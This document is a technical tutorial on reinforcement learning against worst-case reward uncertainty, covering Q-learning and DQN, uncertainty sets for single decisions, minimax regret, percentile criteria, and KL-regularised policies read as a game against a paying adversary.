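# Reinforcement learning against the worst-case reward: single-decision analyses and deep Q-learning methods

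## The problem: acting well when the reward is uncertain

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a numerical reward, and training pushes it towards behaviour that collects more reward over time. The person who writes the function that computes this reward often knows only roughly what it should be. A warehouse operator may be sure that a robot should deliver parcels fast and avoid collisions, but not know whether a collision is as bad as ten late parcels or a thousand. An agent trained on one guess may do badly if the guess is wrong. Another approach is to consider all the reward functions that seem possible and look for the behaviour whose worst result across them is best.

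### States, policies and visit frequencies

The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), a reward function r(s,a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability that the agent chooses each action in each state. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less, so at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. The return of a policy is the expected total discounted reward from following it.

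For uncertain rewards it helps to ask how often the policy visits each state-action pair. The occupancy measure gives this frequency, with later visits discounted:

μ(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The return is then a weighted sum over all states and actions:

J(π, r) = Σ μ(s,a) · r(s,a)

This change of view loses nothing, since dividing μ(s,a) by the total for state s gives back π(a|s).

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a corridor of three squares with an exit at each end. Leaving by the lower exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. Suppose the agent starts in the top square and always moves down. At γ = 0.9, it visits the three squares with discounted frequencies 1, 0.9 and 0.81, so its return is 0.81. If the designer has overstated the exit reward by 0.5, the return is too high by 0.81 × 0.5, or about 0.4. An error in the reward for moving up would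 change nothing, because this policy never moves up. The harm from a reward error therefore depends on how often the policy makes the move whose reward is wrong. The return is linear in the reward, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, bases its whole treatment of uncertain rewards on this property.

### Q-learning with a table and with a network

Most agents do not know the transition probabilities and have to learn from experience. Many of them learn a Q-function, Q(s,a), which is the discounted reward expected from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. For the best possible policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

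Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

Here E is the average over next states s′. Setting a Q-value to the right-hand side is called a Bellman backup. Once the agent has the correct Q-values, it only needs to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Tabular Q-learning keeps one entry for every state-action pair. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, it shifts the entry part of the way, by a learning rate η, towards a sampled version of the backup:

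Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η · [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

In Murphy's corridor, with η = 1 and all entries starting at 0, the first episode sets the value of moving down from the bottom square to 1. The second sets the value for the middle square to 0.9, and the third sets the value for the top square to 0.81, which matches the return above. The update uses the best next action rather than the one the agent takes next, so the agent can learn from old data or while exploring with random actions. The table converges to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

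A table is useless when the state is a screen image. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a neural network, the deep Q-network or DQN, which takes the state as input and has one output for each action. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce the squared error (y − Q(s,a;θ))², where the target is

y = r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′,a′;θ⁻)

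The agent stores its past transitions in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it. This lets it use each transition many times and breaks up the correlation between consecutive moves. The symbol θ⁻ stands for the parameters of the target network, a frozen copy of the main network that the algorithm refreshes at fixed intervals so that the target does not shift with every update. In 2013 this kind of agent beat earlier learning methods on six of seven Atari games and a human expert on three. The training reward differed from the game score, because Mnih and colleagues set every positive reward to 1 and every negative reward to −1 so that one learning rate would work for all the games. They conceded that this might hurt performance, since the agent could not tell large rewards from small ones.

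The convergence result for tables does not carry over to neural networks. Murphy describes a seven-state problem in which every reward is zero, yet the parameters of a simple linear value function grow without limit. This divergence comes from combining approximation, targets built from the learner's own estimates, and data from a policy other than the one being learned. Target networks help in practice and now have some theoretical support. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Zhang et al. (2023) with sufficient conditions under which a version of DQN converges.

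DQN also tends to overestimate. Its target takes the largest of several noisy estimates, and the largest is often large because of its noise. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, proved a lower bound for the case in which all m actions in a state have the same true value. If the estimates are right on average but have a mean squared error of C, the largest one is too high by at least √(C/(m−1)). With five actions and C = 1, that is half a unit. Their remedy, double DQN, picks the next action with the main network and evaluates it with the target network:

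y = r + γ · Q(s′, a\*; θ⁻), where a\* is the action with the highest Q(s′,a;θ)

On Atari, DQN's estimates ended well above the returns its policies earned, and in some games the score fell as the overestimation began. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the true values. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) points out that Double DQN only partly corrects the overestimation, because its target network is an older copy of the main one and the two share many of their errors. The bias matters especially for worst-case methods, which lower their value estimates to allow for reward errors, because an upward bias of the same size cancels that reduction.

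### The worst-case objective as a game

Call the reward function that the designer has written down or estimated the nominal reward, and let R be the uncertainty set, the set of reward functions that the designer treats as possible. The designer fixes R before choosing a policy. The worst-case return of a policy is its lowest return over R, and the aim is to make this as high as possible:

max over π, min over r in R, of Σ μ(s,a) · r(s,a)

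This is a zero-sum game between the agent and an imagined adversary. The agent first commits to a policy. The adversary sees that policy, including its probabilities, but not how the agent's random choices will turn out. It then chooses one reward function from R, which holds for the whole run.

That last point is why random policies can help. Suppose there are two actions and two possible reward functions, one giving a reward of 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and the other the reverse. A policy that always takes the same action has a worst-case return of 0, while choosing by coin flip gives an expected return of ½ under either reward function. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* gives a similar example, where the optimal probability is one half, and proves that if R is closed and bounded, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. However, the best policy may depend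 on where the agent starts. If R links rewards in different states, the worst-case value of a parameter may be high for one starting state and low for another, and then no single policy is best from every starting state.

In the coin-flip example, the agent would gain by moving second if the adversary had to commit to one of the two functions, because the agent could then take the action that gives a reward of 1. If R also contains all the averages of the two functions, the adversary can pick the even mixture, which gives ½ for each action, and the agent gets ½ whoever moves first. More generally, the order of play does not affect the value of the game when R is convex (it contains every average of its members), closed and bounded. This follows from von Neumann's minimax theorem, because the return is linear in each of μ and r, and the possible occupancy measures also form a convex set. Adding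 the averages to R does not lower the return the agent can guarantee when it moves first, because the minimum of a linear function over a set does not change when averages of the set's members are added.

One can therefore compute the value from the adversary's side, by finding the reward function that minimises the best achievable return. *An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems* (2020) states the problem in this form, and mentions a specialised algorithm by McMahan and co-authors that has been used in robots playing laser tag. However, a policy that is optimal against the adversary's reward function need not be the robust policy. Against the even mixture above, always taking the first action does as well as flipping a coin, but its worst-case return is 0.

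The objective is also pessimistic by design. Suppose action A gives a reward of 0 under one reward function and 10 under another, while action B gives 1 under both. The policy that maximises the worst-case reward always chooses B, giving up a possible gain of 9 to avoid a possible loss of 1. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) instead uses minimax regret, which minimises the policy's largest possible shortfall from the best policy for the true reward function. In this example, the minimax-regret policy chooses A with probability 0.9, and its expected shortfall is 0.9 under either function. The worst-case objective suits a designer who needs a guaranteed minimum reward, but whether it produces a sensible policy depends on the set R.

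### A single decision is the smallest case

If the run ends after one action in one state, the occupancy measure is just the policy, and the objective shrinks to

max over π, min over r in R, of Σ π(a) · r(a)

A single decision is much easier to analyse than a longer problem, and the analysis is useful for both. In a longer problem, the value of a state under a policy is Σ π(a|s) · Q(s,a), which has the same form as the expected reward of a single decision, with Q-values in place of rewards. A method for the single decision can therefore run inside each state of a longer problem.

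The substitution needs some care because a Q-value accumulates the errors of all the rewards that come after it. If each reward may be wrong by up to ε, a Q-value for a fixed policy may be wrong by up to ε/(1−γ), which is 10ε at γ = 0.9 and 100ε at γ = 0.99. The errors in different Q-values are also related. Two actions that lead to the same later state share the error in that state's reward, so the adversary cannot always lower one Q-value without changing the other. Treating the errors as independent still gives a valid guarantee if the range is wide enough, but the guarantee may be lower than necessary.

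### Four problems that share the word "robust"

*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) writes robust reinforcement learning as one max-min formula in which the observed state, the action, the transitions or the reward may be uncertain. These are different problems, and titles seldom reveal which one a paper addresses. According to *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (2012), most early worst-case work dealt with uncertain transitions, alone or together with uncertain rewards. Recent papers still use "robust" for both cases. In *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a "robust MDP" has a known reward and uncertain transitions, whereas *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) gives transitions and rewards separate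 uncertainty sets and error budgets.

The difference is clearest in the target of the Bellman backup. The first two rows assume a rectangular set, in which the adversary chooses the error separately for each state-action pair. In a coupled set, a constraint such as a shared budget links the errors.

| Problem | Target for Q(s,a) | What the adversary leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain rewards | lowest possible r(s,a), plus γ × expected value of the next state | transitions, observations |
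| Uncertain transitions | r(s,a), plus γ × lowest possible expected value of the next state | rewards, observations |
| Perturbed observations | r(s,a), plus γ × expected lowest Q-value among the next actions an attacker can provoke | rewards, transitions |
| Falsified rewards in training | the reported reward, plus γ × expected value of the next state | the true reward |

Changing the transitions changes where the agent goes, and therefore the occupancy measure, so the return is no longer linear in the uncertain quantity. Derman and colleagues note that without rectangular sets the problem can be NP-hard, meaning that an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (Wang and Zou, 2021) uses a rectangular set in which an adversary may replace a fixed fraction of each transition distribution with any other distribution. Stated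 with rewards instead of the paper's costs, a fraction of 0.1 gives a learning target with 90% of the weight on the state the agent reached and 10% on the worst state in the whole state space. The paper's tabular algorithm provably converges, but it protects against errors in the simulator, not in the reward.

The term "worst-case reward" is most misleading in work on perturbed observations. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) introduced WocaR-RL, a training method also applied to DQN, and described it as optimising this quantity. Here the term means a policy's return while an attacker distorts what the agent sees at every step, within a set distance of the true state. The reward function never changes. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, WocaR-RL earned 20% more reward under the strongest attack than the best earlier method, with about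 half the training samples. This is a good result against tampered sensors, but it isn't evidence that the method can handle a badly specified reward.

When someone falsifies the rewards during training, the true reward stays the same but the agent's data are wrong. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than sixty tasks, separates this from a real change of reward: one module alters the reward that the agent observes, another alters the reward that the environment gives, and only the environment's reward counts towards the agent's score. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by timing, distinguishing poisoned training data from attacks on a trained agent. An uncertainty set over rewards requires no attacker, since the adversary is only a device for finding the worst case. Adversarial bandits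 are a different problem, in which the rewards of a repeated choice may change from round to round. Success is measured by regret, the gap between what the learner earned and what the best single action would have earned over the same rounds.

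## One decision: choosing the set of possible rewards and the best response

For a single decision, the designer needs only a nominal reward for each action and an uncertainty set around those rewards. The best policy depends on the set's shape as well as its size. Two sets may allow the same maximum error in each reward but lead to different policies, because only one allows all the rewards to be off by that maximum at once. The basic shapes are separate intervals, a ball and a finite list of candidates, and each suits a different kind of evidence.

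### Separate intervals

Suppose the reward of each action a lies within a distance w(a) of its nominal value r(a), and an error in one reward puts no limit on the errors in the others. Whatever the policy, the adversary does the most damage by moving every reward to its lower end. The worst-case return is then

Σ π(a) · (r(a) − w(a))

The worst-case expected reward is an average of the lower ends of the intervals. An average never exceeds its largest term, so the best response is to always play the action with the highest lower end. If action one has a reward of 1.1 ± 0.6 and action two has a reward of 0.8 ± 0.1, the lower ends are 0.5 and 0.7, so the agent should always play action two, although action one has the higher nominal reward. If the designer knew every reward equally well, the intervals would have equal width, the lower ends would have the same order as the nominal rewards, and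 the worst-case analysis would not change the choice.

They suit a designer who has separate evidence about each action, such as repeated measurements. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, set the width with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to stray from the true mean. For k actions, n(a) measurements of action a, and noise with tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the half-width is

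w(a) = √( 2 ln(k/δ) / n(a) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, no true mean lies below the lower end of its interval. For two actions and δ = 0.05, a half-width of 0.6 requires about 21 measurements, and a half-width of 0.1 about 740. In the example, action one could be a new option the designer has barely tried, and action two an old one with a long record.

People can also supply intervals. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, by Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier, uses questions such as "is this reward at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the current interval, so each answer halves the interval. People find it hard to quantify how strongly they prefer something, so the designer can instead ask them to choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. These intervals have no confidence level, and their width remains a matter of judgement.

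### A ball around the nominal reward

Intervals allow every reward to have its worst error at the same time, which is unlikely if the errors come from independent noise. A Euclidean ball instead limits the errors jointly. It contains every reward function r + e whose error vector e has length ‖e‖ = √(Σ e(a)²) of at most ρ. One reward may still be wrong by ρ, but then all the others must be exact.

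Against a policy π, the adversary looks for the error that makes π·e = Σ π(a) · e(a) as low as possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, π·e is never below −‖π‖ · ‖e‖, and so never below −ρ‖π‖. The error e = −ρπ/‖π‖ reaches this limit. The worst-case return is therefore

π·r − ρ‖π‖

Derman and colleagues derived the same penalty for each state of a longer problem. The length ‖π‖ is 1 if the agent always plays the same action, and 1/√k if it plays k actions with equal probability. Mixing actions therefore lowers both the penalty and the nominal reward.

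Suppose the nominal rewards are 1.1 for action one and 0.8 for action two, and the policy always chooses action one. Moving a small probability ε to action two lowers the expected nominal reward by 0.3ε. It also reduces the length ‖π‖ by about ε, so the penalty falls by about ρε. The move raises the worst-case return only if ρ is greater than 0.3, the gap between the two rewards. The worst-case return is a concave function of the policy, so if a small move does not help, no larger one will.

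The exact solution is easiest to find from the adversary's side. To hold the agent to a level x, the adversary must bring every reward above x down to x. The lowest level it can afford uses the whole radius:

Σ (r(a) − x)² = ρ², summed over the actions with r(a) > x

By the minimax theorem, this x is also the most the agent can guarantee. The worst error for a policy is proportional to the policy itself, and here the error for each action is the excess of its nominal reward r(a) over x. So the optimal policy plays each action in proportion to r(a) − x, and never plays an action whose nominal reward is below x. Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023) proved this rule for a single state in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* and used it inside longer problems.

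With ρ = 0.5, the equation (1.1 − x)² + (0.8 − x)² = 0.25 gives x ≈ 0.630. The rewards 1.1 and 0.8 exceed x by 0.470 and 0.170, so the agent plays action one with probability 0.470/0.640 ≈ 0.734. The adversary responds to this optimal mixture by lowering both rewards to 0.630. Always playing action one would guarantee only 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.600. Other radii give the following results.

| Radius ρ | Probability of action one | Best guarantee | Guarantee from action one alone |
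|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.734 | 0.630 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.259 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.553 | −0.456 | −0.900 |

As the radius grows, the policy approaches a coin flip, because the nominal difference of 0.3 becomes small compared with the possible errors.

A ball is a natural choice when the errors in the estimates are independent and normal with the same standard deviation σ. For two actions, a radius of 2.45σ then covers the true rewards with 95% probability. Ten actions require a radius of 4.28σ because there are more errors to add up. The radius of 0.5 in the example corresponds to σ ≈ 0.20, which is the standard error from averaging 24 measurements of each action if the noise in one measurement has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are correlated or have different standard deviations, an ellipsoid is a better choice than a ball.

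Kumar and colleagues also solved the problem for other measures of total error. If ρ limits the sum of the absolute errors, the best policy gives equal probability to a group of top actions. The set of rewards within this limit suits a designer who suspects that one entry in the reward table is wrong by up to ρ but does not know which. It consists of the rewards with a single such error and all their averages, and including the averages does not change the guarantee. In the example with ρ = 0.5, the best policy is an even mixture, which guarantees 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.700. The Euclidean ball gave 0.630, and intervals of ±0.5 would give 0.600. All three sets let any one reward be wrong by 0.5, and the guarantees differ only because some sets let the adversary combine more errors than others.

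### A finite list of candidates

Sometimes we are unsure which of a few complete reward functions is correct. For example, two experts may disagree about the goal, or an instruction may have two readings. Suppose there are three actions and two candidate reward functions.

| Action | Reward under candidate 1 | Reward under candidate 2 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | 1 | 0 |
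| Three | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

As before, a fair coin flip between actions one and two guarantees 0.5. Adding action three does not raise this guarantee, because the three actions pay 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4 when averaged over the two candidate reward functions, and no mixture of them averages more than 0.5. A designer who ranks actions by their minimum reward would pick action three and get 0.4. This is the interval solution, which lets the rewards of actions one and two vary independently between 0 and 1. It therefore allows both actions to pay 0, which neither expert believes.

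For a longer list, a linear program finds the best policy by choosing π and the largest number v such that the expected reward under every candidate is at least v. The designer has no radius to set but must decide which candidates to include. If the list leaves out the true reward function, the guarantee may fail. If it includes an absurd one, that candidate may determine the whole policy. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, used lists of sampled models. They needed the samples to cover the range of possible models but did not need a probability for each one. Because each sample was a complete model, it preserved the dependencies between its errors.

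Partial evidence about the reward can often be written as linear inequalities, such as "a collision is at least as bad as ten late parcels", which give a set of possible rewards with flat sides. Regan and Boutilier used this description in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, where the inequalities may come from an expert's bounds, answers to comparison questions or observed behaviour. Because the expected reward is linear in the reward function, some corner of the set is always a worst case, so only the corners need to be considered. There can be very many corners, but a linear program can work with the inequalities directly.

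### Why mixing works, and when it fails

The three-action example shows why the agent's best guarantee equals the lowest cap that the adversary can impose, as the minimax theorem states. If we plot each policy's expected reward under candidate 1 on the horizontal axis and under candidate 2 on the vertical axis, the policies fill a triangle with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). This triangle does not overlap the region where both coordinates are above 0.5. A straight line can always separate two convex shapes that do not overlap, and here it is the line on which the two coordinates add up to 1.

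That line contains the adversary's strategy of giving the two candidates equal weight. The same construction works for any finite list. It requires both sides to have convex sets of options, which the agent gets by randomising and the adversary by averaging candidates. An agent that cannot randomise must choose one of the three corners and can guarantee only 0.4, while the adversary's cap stays at 0.5.

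Mixing fails against an adversary who sees the drawn action before choosing the reward function. The adversary can then pick the worst function for that particular action, and the worst-case return becomes

Σ π(a) · (lowest possible r(a))

This is again an average, so a fixed action is best. In the three-action example the guarantee drops from 0.5 to 0.4, and for the ball with ρ = 0.5 it drops from 0.630 to 0.600. Nothing changes for intervals, because the adversary picks the lower end of each one anyway.

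The appropriate adversary depends on whether the unknown quantity could react to the action. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example from stock control with uncertain demand. An adversary that sees the order could choose low demand after every large order and high demand after every small one, which is more power than it would naturally have. The example concerns transitions, but the same reasoning applies to rewards. A designer who is unsure which of two fixed reward functions is right does not expect the answer to depend on which action the agent randomly picks.

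A reasonable objection remains, which is that once the coin has selected action one, the agent holds a bet that pays 1 or 0 and, by its own worst-case standard, would now prefer action three. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, studied people who dislike unknown probabilities and separated two kinds of randomisation. A draw made after the unknown state is settled averages the payoffs within each state and so reduces the risk, while a draw made before then leaves the person with an uncertain bet whatever the result. In their example, a coin decides between bets on the temperature in Athens and in Beijing. The coin offers no protection and makes two unfamiliar cities matter instead of one, and the people in their model avoid it.

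The guarantee of 0.5 is thus an expected value, which makes most sense when the agent faces the same decision many times with a fresh draw each time, and is less convincing for a single irreversible choice. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* adds that a random policy can be hard to explain in medicine, where a random number generator would partly determine the treatment. If the action is divisible, like a budget whose returns are proportional to the money spent, the designer can split it between the two options and get 0.5 for certain. Randomisation still cannot be dismissed altogether, because *Dice-sion Making under Uncertainty* proves that for any risk measure that is averse to unknown probabilities and meets a mild continuity condition, a random decision strictly beats every fixed one in some problem.

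### Return or regret

In the earlier example, action A returns 10 under one candidate and 0 under the other, while action B returns 1 under both. B has the higher worst-case return. A is the better choice under minimax regret, even if the agent may not randomise, because A's largest regret is 1 and B's is 9.

The worst-case return requires all candidates to share a meaningful zero point. In the three-action example, subtracting 5 from every reward under candidate 1 leaves its preferences unchanged but makes it the worst case for every policy. Candidate 2 then no longer affects the choice, and the worst-case method always plays action one. Regret does not change, because the subtraction also lowers the best payoff under candidate 1 by 5. This matters for reward functions learned from comparisons between outcomes, since comparisons reveal differences in reward but not where zero lies.

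Regret has its own weakness, because an option nobody would choose can change the decision. If we add an action C that pays −5 under the first candidate and 11 under the second, the largest regrets become 11 for A, 10 for B and 15 for C. Minimax regret then switches from A to B, although C is the worst of the three. B has the best worst-case return with or without C.

Regret is also harder to compute over a sequence of decisions. Xu and Mannor (2009) proved in *Parametric regret in uncertain Markov decision processes* that finding the minimax-regret strategy under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, and proposed algorithms that are efficient under favourable conditions. For a single decision with linear constraints on the rewards, solving one linear program per alternative action gives a policy's largest regret. In a sequence, the alternatives are whole policies, and a problem with only ten states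 and five actions in each has nearly ten million deterministic policies.

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, by Regan and Boutilier, compared minimax regret with the worst-case criterion. They generated 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, gave each of the 50 rewards an interval of possible values, and ran an algorithm that used answers to questions to narrow the intervals. When the algorithm used minimax regret to compute its policy and choose its questions, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. The total length of the intervals was still 68% of its initial value, so most of the uncertainty did not matter for the decision. In a computing task with 900 state-action pairs, the regret method's questions covered 12% of the pairs and the worst-case method's covered 68%.

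After the first few questions, the regret method even had the higher worst-case return, because its questions had removed more of the relevant uncertainty. For a given set of rewards, the worst-case policy still maximises that return by definition, so the result does not show that minimax regret is a better way to maximise it. The regret method's policies were also much closer to optimal under the true rewards, which the experimenters had drawn at random. This is evidence for minimax regret when the true reward is typical of the set, but it is little evidence about unusually bad cases.

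### Is the worst case too cautious?

Rigter and colleagues state the common complaint that worst-case planning often produces policies that perform poorly in most of the possible scenarios. They add that independent intervals make this worse, because all parameters can take their worst values at once. This second problem comes from the choice of set. In the three-action example, a designer who replaces the intervals with the actual list of possible rewards raises the guarantee from 0.4 to 0.5 without taking any more risk. A designer can also soften the set's boundary by penalizing the adversary for each departure from the nominal reward.

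A better set of possible rewards does not settle the choice between A and B, however, because the list of candidates in that example is already exact. A designer who thinks the two candidates are about equally likely may still find it unreasonable to choose B. A Bayesian designer gives each candidate a probability and maximises the average reward, so A wins whenever the candidate that gives it a reward of 10 has a probability above 0.1. But the probabilities are difficult to justify. Androulakis and Dimitrakakis (2014), in *Generalised Entropy MDPs and Minimax Regret*, instead considered planning for the worst possible prior, which leads to a zero-sum game. If every prior over a finite list is allowed, this is the same as maximising the worst-case return, because the adversary's weights on the candidates are themselves a prior.

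Tail-risk criteria lie between the Bayesian average and the worst case. Conditional value at risk, for example, averages the return over the worst share α of the designer's beliefs, so it equals the Bayesian average at α = 1 and the worst case when α is small. Suppose the two candidates are equally likely and α = 0.8. The worst 80% of the beliefs about A then consists of 50% at a payoff of 0 and 30% at a payoff of 10. This averages 3.75, which makes A much better than B. B is the better choice only if α is below 5/9.

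Delage and Mannor, in *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, proposed a percentile criterion as a compromise between optimism and pessimism. The designer picks a probability, such as 95%, and looks for the policy that reaches the highest return with at least that probability. For one decision with independent normal beliefs about the rewards, the expected reward of a policy has a standard deviation of σ‖π‖. The level it reaches with 95% probability is therefore

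π·r − 1.645σ‖π‖

This is the ball formula with a smaller radius. In the earlier example with σ ≈ 0.20, the radius shrinks from 0.5 to about 0.34, and the probability of action one rises from 0.734 to about 0.91. If the designer asks for only 90%, the radius is about 0.26, which is less than the gap of 0.3, so the agent always plays action one. Using the larger ball is more cautious because it covers the errors of all policies at once, while the percentile concerns only the policy in use. For longer problems, *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty* found that some versions of the criterion can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable.

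Xiao and colleagues tested the case for caution more directly, for a designer who has a fixed set of measurements and must choose one action. They compared a cautious rule, which picks the action whose interval has the highest lower end, with rules that pick the action with the highest estimate or the highest upper end. All of them achieve the smallest possible worst-case regret up to a logarithmic factor, so worst-case regret gives no strong reason to prefer or avoid the cautious rule.

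The rules do differ on particular problems. The cautious rule does well if the data contain many measurements of at least one good action, even if they reveal little about the rest. The optimistic rule needs many measurements of all the actions that are worse than some good one, so that it can reject them. Suppose that five of ten actions, picked at random, have plenty of data and the others have one measurement each. The cautious rule then has the better regret bound with a probability of at least 99.6%. In simulations with 100 actions, the cautious rule did better when the data concentrated on a good action, and the optimistic rule did better when only the near-optimal actions had little data. The cautious rule therefore suits records left by competent decision-makers, who mostly chose good actions. If the records cover only poor actions, it will keep choosing one of them over a better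 action with too few measurements.

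## One decision: an adversary who pays to change the reward

The sets in the previous section let the adversary use any error inside the set without penalty and no error outside it, but a designer's evidence rarely supports such a sharp boundary. Alternatively, the designer can let the adversary change the rewards by any amount, with a penalty that grows with the change. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, showed that this game is equivalent to a common way of training agents, in which the designer subtracts a penalty from the expected reward when the policy moves away from a reference policy. Designers mostly add the penalty on the policy for other reasons, such as steadier training, so the protection against reward errors is a side effect.

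### From a penalty on the policy to a price for the adversary

The reference policy π0 describes what the agent would do before taking the reward into account. It might be an older policy or a uniform choice among the actions. The agent then maximises

Σ π(a) · r(a) − (1/β) · Σ π(a) · log( π(a)/π0(a) )

The left-hand sum is the expected nominal reward. The right-hand sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π0, which is zero if the two policies are equal and grows as π concentrates on actions that are rare under π0. A larger β weakens the penalty on this divergence. Ortega and Lee call the expression the free energy, a term from physics. They motivate it with an agent that starts from π0 and has limited computation for improving on it. This motivation does not assume that the reward is uncertain.

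The adversary appears once we rewrite the penalty with its convex conjugate. Let Δr(a) be the amount by which the reward of action a falls, so that a negative value is an increase. The conjugate of a regulariser Ω is

Ω\*(Δr) = max over π of [ Σ π(a) · Δr(a) − Ω(π) ]

Taking the conjugate twice gives back the original function if that function is convex and well behaved, as the KL divergence is. The penalty is therefore itself the result of a maximisation over reward changes:

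(1/β) · KL = max over Δr of [ Σ π(a) · Δr(a) − (1/β) · ( Σ π0(a) · exp(β·Δr(a)) − 1 ) ]

A little calculus confirms this. The derivative of the bracket with respect to Δr(a) is π(a) − π0(a)·exp(β·Δr(a)), which is zero at

Δr(a) = (1/β) · log( π(a)/π0(a) )

At this point the exponential terms add up to Σ π(a) = 1, so the subtracted part vanishes, and what remains is the KL divergence divided by β. Because the agent's objective contains the penalty with a minus sign, the maximum becomes a minimum, and the agent's problem turns into a game:

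max over π, min over Δr, of Σ π(a) · (r(a) − Δr(a)) + (1/β) · ( Σ π0(a) · exp(β·Δr(a)) − 1 )

The agent commits to a policy, and the adversary then lowers some rewards and pays to do so. With two actions, uniform π0 and β = 1, lowering one reward by 1 costs the adversary 0.86 and lowering it by 2 costs 3.19. Raising a reward earns a refund, but the refund for one action never exceeds 0.5, however large the increase. At β = 10, lowering one reward by 1 costs about 1,100, so the adversary can make only small reductions.

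*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) scales the penalty this way. Ortega and Lee use Σ π0(a)·exp(β·Δr(a)), without the factor 1/β, which shifts all the adversary's changes by the same constant, (log β)/β, and does not change the agent's best policy.

### The best policy and its value

We can find the best policy without solving the game. Define

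V = (1/β) · log Σ π0(a) · exp(β·r(a))

π\*(a) = π0(a) · exp(β·r(a)) / Σ π0(b) · exp(β·r(b))

where the sum in the denominator runs over all actions b. Taking the logarithm of the second line and rearranging gives r(a) = V + (1/β)·log(π\*(a)/π0(a)). If we insert this into the agent's objective, then for any policy π the objective equals

V − (1/β) · Σ π(a) · log( π(a)/π\*(a) )

The sum is the KL divergence of π from π\*, which is never negative and is zero only if the policies are equal. So π\* is the unique best policy and V is its value. This policy, often called a softmax, multiplies each reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

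The adversary's best reply to π\* follows from the formula for Δr above:

Δr(a) = (1/β) · log( π\*(a)/π0(a) ) = r(a) − V

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrated the game with nominal rewards of 1.1 and 0.8, the pair used in the previous section for the ball. With a uniform reference policy, the formulas give these results:

| β | Probability of action one | Value V | Reduction for action one | Reduction for action two |
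|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.507 | 0.951 | 0.149 | −0.151 |
| 1 | 0.574 | 0.961 | 0.139 | −0.161 |
| 10 | 0.953 | 1.036 | 0.064 | −0.236 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.093 | 0.007 | −0.293 |

In every row the adversary lowers the better reward and raises the worse one until both equal V. At β = 1, for example, 1.1 − 0.139 and 0.8 + 0.161 are both 0.961.

### Why the adversary leaves the agent indifferent

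At β = 1, the adversary lowers the reward for action one and raises the reward for action two. The agent plays action one with probability 0.574, so each unit taken off that action's reward lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.574. The adversary's price per unit starts at 0.5 and rises with the size of the reduction. The adversary stops when the price reaches 0.574, at a reduction of 0.139. The agent plays action two with probability 0.426, so each unit added to that action's reward raises the agent's expected reward by 0.426. The adversary still profits at first, because its refund starts at 0.5 per unit. The refund falls as the increase grows, and the adversary stops when the refund reaches 0.426, at an increase of 0.161.

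Ortega and Lee proved that at the solution of every game of this kind, all actions have the same changed reward. They first swap the order of play, which does not change the value here. The agent now sees the changed rewards and puts all its probability on the actions with the highest reward. Suppose some action has a lower reward. The agent never plays it, so the adversary can raise its reward without helping the agent and collect a larger refund. But if the adversary keeps raising it, the action's reward eventually exceeds all the others, which contradicts the assumption, so all the changed rewards must be equal. Nash equilibria have the same property, because a player who mixes between actions must be indifferent between them.

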